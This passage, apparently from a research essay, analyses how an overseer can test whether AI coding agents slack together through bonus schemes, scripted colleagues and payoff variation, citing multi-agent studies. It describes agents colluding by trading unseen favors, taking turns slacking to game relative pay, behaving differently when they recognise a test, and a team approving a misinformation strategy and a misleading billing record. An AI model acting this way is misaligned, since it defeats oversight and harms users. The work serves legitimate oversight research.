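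The differences grow quickly in larger teams. In one of Winter's examples, a project succeeds only if three tasks do, and an agent that slacks completes its task half the time. The agents' costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest scheme under which the only equilibrium is for all three to work pays them about 8, 4 and 2. If they could be trusted to reach that equilibrium even when others exist, paying each of them about 2 would be enough, for less than half the total payment.

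Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) found in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that keeping the bonuses private saves some of this money. In their scheme, the organization draws two consecutive numbers at random, such as 6 and 7, and privately gives one to each agent to set its bonus. An agent with number 1 gets 8.33, which is enough to make it careful whatever its colleague does. An agent with number 2 knows that its colleague is equally likely to have number 1 or number 3. It therefore has at least an even chance of a careful colleague, so a little more than 7.14 is enough. An agent with number 3 can rely on number 2 in the same way, and so on up the list. If the list is long, nearly every agent gets just over 7.14, and identical agents get the same pay.

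| Team bonus scheme | Bonuses if both modules pass | Expected payment to both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest with a careful equilibrium, slacking still possible | 6.25 and 6.25 | 8.00 |
| Careful work best for both, whatever the other does | 8.33 and 8.33 | 10.67 |
| Unequal public bonuses (Winter) | 8.33 and 6.25 | 9.33 |
| Private bonuses (Halac and colleagues) | 7.14 and 7.14 | 9.14 |

Careful work also becomes risk-dominant at the private bonus of 7.14, because both calculations assume a 50% chance that an agent's colleague is careful.

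The saving depends on secrecy. Halac and colleagues show that private offers do no better than public ones if agents can prove their offers to each other. AI workers that share files might be able to do this. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, finds that a firm can also avoid unequal pay if it chooses both how workers' efforts combine to produce success and what it pays them.

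Glover describes a much cheaper remedy for the two-agent bonus example. Each agent also forecasts whether its own module will pass, earning 0.1 for correctly forecasting a pass and 0.12 for correctly forecasting a failure. A careful agent's module passes at least 65 percent of the time, so the agent earns more on average by forecasting a pass. A cursory agent's module passes half the time, so the agent earns more on average by forecasting a failure, which reveals that its work was cursory.

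The organization then sets each agent's bonus at 10.1 if the agent's colleague forecasts a pass and 20.1 if the colleague forecasts a failure. An agent with a careful colleague gets 0.08 if it is careful and 0.06 if it slacks. With a cursory colleague, it gets 2.08 if it is careful and 2.07 if it slacks. Careful work is better in both cases, so both agents work carefully and forecast passes, and the organization never pays the higher bonus. It pays each agent 1.08 per round on average, compared with 1 at a bonus of 10 and 2 at a bonus of 20. By making the forecast rewards smaller, it can bring the extra cost as close to zero as it likes.

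This requires each agent's own effort to affect its result more than its colleague's effort does, which is the case here. Each agent must also trust its colleague to forecast in its own interest.

The forecast scheme is inexpensive for a manager but a poor test of goals. An agent loses only 0.01 points by slacking next to a cursory colleague, so two agents could slack together if they valued each other's scores at half a percent of their own, or if careful work actually lowered their scores by 1.01 instead of 1. Language models that are nearly indifferent between options also tend to choose based on things like the order in which the options are listed. With a bonus of 40, an agent loses a full point by slacking next to a cursory colleague, so slacking would be much harder to explain in these ways.

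### Changing expectations and leaving the incentives alone

The opposite kind of test keeps every payoff the same and changes only what might influence the agents' choice between equilibria.

One version combines the two approaches. The organization raises the bonus to 25 for a few weeks, until the project's history is full of careful work, and then returns it to 15. The incentives are then the same as when the agents slacked. To choose careful work, an agent that follows its score needs to be only one-third sure that its colleague will be careful, and the new history gives it reason to be that sure.

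If the agents stay careful, their earlier slacking probably depended on what they expected of each other. This result also rules out a strong protective goal, because joint careful work isn't an equilibrium at a bonus of 15 if the agents value each other's scores at more than two-thirds of their own. They could still have a weaker protective goal, such as one that puts a weight of 0.2 on each other's scores.

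If the agents go back to slacking, the overseer learns less. They may want to protect each other, or they may have a habit that the history didn't change. But they may also care only about scores, remember that joint slacking earns them higher ones, and expect each other to return to it.

Changing the names and order of the options is easier still. Foster's experiments found that models often favor whichever action comes first in the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reran repeated games with the labels and order switched and found that the models' bias followed the letter that named an action, not its position. An experimenter therefore has to vary which action is called A or B separately from which action is listed first.

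| Prompt | Model that favors the letter A | Model that favors the first option | Model that favors cursory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means careful and comes first | careful | careful | cursory |
| A means careful and comes second | careful | cursory | cursory |
| A means cursory and comes first | cursory | cursory | cursory |
| A means cursory and comes second | cursory | careful | cursory |

The three models would look the same on the third prompt alone. The four prompts together distinguish them, though a model that favors cursory work in all four may still be doing so out of habit.

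In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models had to choose the same option as another player without communicating, and they succeeded about 85 percent of the time when the prompt gave the payoffs. Shuffling the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, even though the payoffs stayed the same, so part of their success must have come from the order of the options.

Affonso drew one of six pairs of letters for each trial and shuffled the order of the options in every round, so a preference for a letter or a position can't explain the large differences in cooperation between models. By contrast, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always called the options A and B and listed them in that order. In its stag hunt, A was the cooperative action, so a model biased toward the letter A would have looked cooperative. The paper calls this an unresolved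 question.

An overseer can also change an agent's colleagues. Suppose an agent slacks at a bonus of 15 when paired with copies of itself but is careful with other models. It may favor its copies, or it may expect them to slack. Newly added models also bring their own habits, like the opening prices in Lee's markets, and these alone could change the overall result. The overseer should therefore look at what the agents that stayed do.

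### Finding the point at which agents switch

An organization can test a range of bonuses and record where the agents switch from cursory to careful work. Among agents with live colleagues, risk dominance would explain a switch at about 13.3, and payoff dominance would explain a switch at 20. Slacking at bonuses well above 20 needs some other explanation.

The switching points are easier to interpret if a script replaces the colleague. When an agent knows that its colleague will always be careful, or always cursory, it doesn't have to guess what the colleague will do, so equilibrium selection no longer affects its choice. The agent faces an ordinary decision, and the table gives the bonus at which it should start to work carefully.

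| Agent | Colleague always careful | Colleague always cursory |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its score, true cost 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Cares only about its score, true cost 1.2 | 12 | 24 |
| Values its colleague's score at 0.2 of its own, true cost 1 | 11.1 | 33.3 |

At a bonus of 15 with a live colleague, the last two agents would be almost impossible to tell apart, because one does best to be careful if it is at least 60 percent sure that its colleague will be careful, and the other if it is at least 61 percent sure. Pairing them with scripts instead separates them. A higher cost raises both switching points by the same proportion, so the switching point with the cursory script stays twice as high as the one with the careful script. A protective goal mostly raises the switching point with the cursory script, because an agent's care takes twice as much from a cursory colleague as from a careful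 one. This test only works if the agent believes that the script's score matters to someone.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports a similar test in a different game. An agent could either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35 or give up that reward and pay a fee to reveal a hidden hazard in another agent's task. The other agent followed a script, and the team succeeded only if the first agent helped. Success was worth a total reward of 1, so the first agent earned more by helping if its share of that reward was more than 0.35 plus the fee.

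Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely. Its switching point was off by only 0.013 on average. It never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as close.

Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 also understood the payoffs. It helped in 46.3 percent of these decisions but in only 14.8 percent of those just below the threshold, so a single switching point describes its behavior poorly. In their written reasoning, both models sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice was more important.

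This is good evidence that the two models were not simply maximizing the payoff in their prompt, and equilibrium selection can't explain it. It is weaker evidence that the models have a lasting concern for other agents. In the full version of the game, with live partners and several more steps, Fable 5 helped in 55.6 percent of cases when there was no fee, 5.6 percent at a fee of 0.15, and none at 0.40. A model that wanted above all to protect others should have helped more often. The test also described the problem as a safety hazard, which may have triggered a habit from safety training.

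GPT-5.6 Sol changed in the other direction. In the full game, helping each other is not an equilibrium at fees above 0.15, because either agent would gain by keeping its own reward. Sol still helped 70 percent of the time at a fee of 0.30. The two versions differ in more than whether the partner is live, but an overseer who had tested Sol only with scripts would have made poor predictions about its behavior in the full game.

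### Telling equilibrium play from other rules

Scripts remove the interaction, so an overseer may prefer to vary the payoffs of live agents and work out what rule they follow. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) studies when this is possible.

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. In one model, the firms always play an equilibrium, and the more profitable firm enters when there is room for only one. In the other, each firm assumes the worst about its rival and stays out whenever its best choice depends on what the rival will do. An observer who doesn't know how much competition reduces profits can't tell the models apart, because each fits the data for some size of that effect. But the models can make opposite predictions about a policy. A subsidy for firms that enter alone would increase the number of markets served in the first model and could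 reduce it in the second.

Kashaev and Salcedo prove that an observer can identify the rule if something shifts each player's payoffs separately, over a wide enough range, and affects the players' choices only through those payoffs. Under some technical assumptions, the observer can then distinguish equilibrium play from other reasonable play, from play that guards against the worst case, and from collusion that maximizes the players' total profit.

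An organization can create this kind of variation by changing one agent's deduction for compute. Suppose it keeps the bonus at 15 and lowers the first agent's deduction from 1 to 0.5. Careful work raises that agent's expected bonus by at least 0.75, so it now does best to be careful whatever its colleague does. The second agent's payoffs haven't changed, but it can work out that the first will be careful, and it does best to be careful when its colleague is. Both agents should therefore switch to careful work if each follows its own score and expects the other to do the same. Agents that maximize their total score would go on slacking, because their scores add up to 3 when both slack and only 1.5 when both are careful.

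The requirement that the change affect choices only through payoffs may well fail for language models. An agent might react to an unfamiliar number in its prompt, or take a lower deduction as a hint that the organization wants careful work. Kashaev and Salcedo show that without this requirement, an observer can't tell equilibrium play from other reasonable kinds of play that lead to different predictions, even in a laboratory where the payoffs are known. The overseer can check for this problem by producing the same payoffs in two ways. For example, it could lower the deduction to 0.5 for some agents and refund 0.5 after careful work for others. If the two groups behave differently, something besides the payoffs is affecting them.

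Finding that agents maximize their combined score wouldn't prove that they care about each other. In Kashaev and Salcedo's model, colluding firms can secretly compensate each other, so each may still want only its own profit. AI workers could similarly trade favors that the overseer doesn't see, such as approving each other's code.

The method also compares only rules the researcher has thought of. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the choice of rule for modeling interactions between AI systems as an open problem. It adds that AI systems may collude in ways people wouldn't expect, which would make the collusion harder to detect.

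### The same model alone and in a team

Another test keeps the model fixed and compares one agent working alone with a team of its copies. If the model behaves badly only in the team, something about the team must contribute. Shen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks, and found an ethics gap between single agents and teams.

Refusals can widen the gap because they received perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents. In a team, the other agents tended to stop emailing a colleague that refused and finish the proposal without it. With Claude Opus 4.1, counting refusals raises the gap on consulting proposals from 2.27 to 2.92 points, so most of the gap came from proposals the agents wrote.

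Another language model graded the proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave proposals from single agents an average of 0.72 and those from teams 0.38.

The software tasks suggest how this happens. One task was to recommend news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories were more popular. Single agents usually combined a language model with fixed rules that filtered out suspicious articles, but teams almost always left out such rules. In one run, an agent came up with a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. The researchers attribute the difference between teams and single agents to narrow tasks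 and to agents failing to object, as in this run.

Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar pattern in a smaller experiment. Five agents with different jobs handled a customer's outage and ended up with a misleading billing record, even after all of them had seen the decisive evidence. A single agent given the same scenario kept the record accurate.

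These results count against the simple explanation that the model wants to do harm and does so whenever it can, because the same model behaved better alone. They don't rule out a goal that appears only when other agents are present, such as a wish to get along with colleagues.

They also don't show that the teams were in a bad equilibrium. The agents had a common task but no individual scores, so we can't calculate whether any of them would have gained by acting differently. The colleague that approved the misinformation strategy may have expected an objection to achieve nothing, or may not have noticed the conflict. Shen and colleagues tried 90 organizations with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and the gap depended little on these differences. But they didn't start identical teams from different histories, for example by giving one team emails in which colleagues took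 ethical objections seriously and the other emails in which colleagues ignored them. If each team went on treating objections as its predecessors had, that would be much better evidence of two equilibria.

The size of the ethics gap also depends on the model. When the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. They found no general gap with OpenAI's models, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Dividing up the work doesn't always make agents behave worse, so an organization has to test the team it intends to use.

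### How these tests can mislead

The high-bonus test works only if the agents meet a single time. At a bonus of 25, agents that expect to meet again can sustain joint slacking with a discount factor of just 0.2. An overseer may also be wrong about whether the agents are isolated, as OpenAI was before the attack on Hugging Face.

Repeated interaction can also create patterns other than joint slacking. In the earlier example with the test suite that breaks half the time, careful work is the only sensible choice in a single round when the bonus is slightly above 50. Glover points out that under relative pay, two workers in repeated rounds can take turns slacking so that the other looks better by comparison. If the coding agents took turns doing careful and cursory work, each would average about 5 per round, instead of the 3 it would get if both were always careful. An overseer who looked only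 for constant slacking would miss this pattern.

Agents may also recognize that they are in a test. The Strange Loop Canon experiment discarded several early scenarios because the models stayed cautious when a scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie. Simple games have a related problem. In *GT-HarmBench*, models given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma chose the self-interested equilibrium action about 91 percent of the time. They were more cooperative in realistic stories, but adding explicit payoffs to those stories made them more selfish. A payoff table makes the incentives clear to the overseer, but it may also prompt the agents to follow them, so agents that seem to follow only the score when given a table could behave differently at work.

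Finally, a change in incentives can alter what the agents expect of each other. Suppose an organization raises the bonus from 15 to 18 and explains that too many agents have been slacking. Both equilibria still exist at 18. The higher bonus makes careful work more attractive, but each agent learns from the explanation that its colleague has probably been slacking, so the agents might go on slacking even if they care only about their scores. The explanation matters less when the bonus is above 20, because an agent that follows its score should then be careful whatever it expects its colleague to do. At lower bonuses, the overseer needs one comparison group that gets the explanation with the bonus left at 15, and another that gets the new bonus without the explanation.
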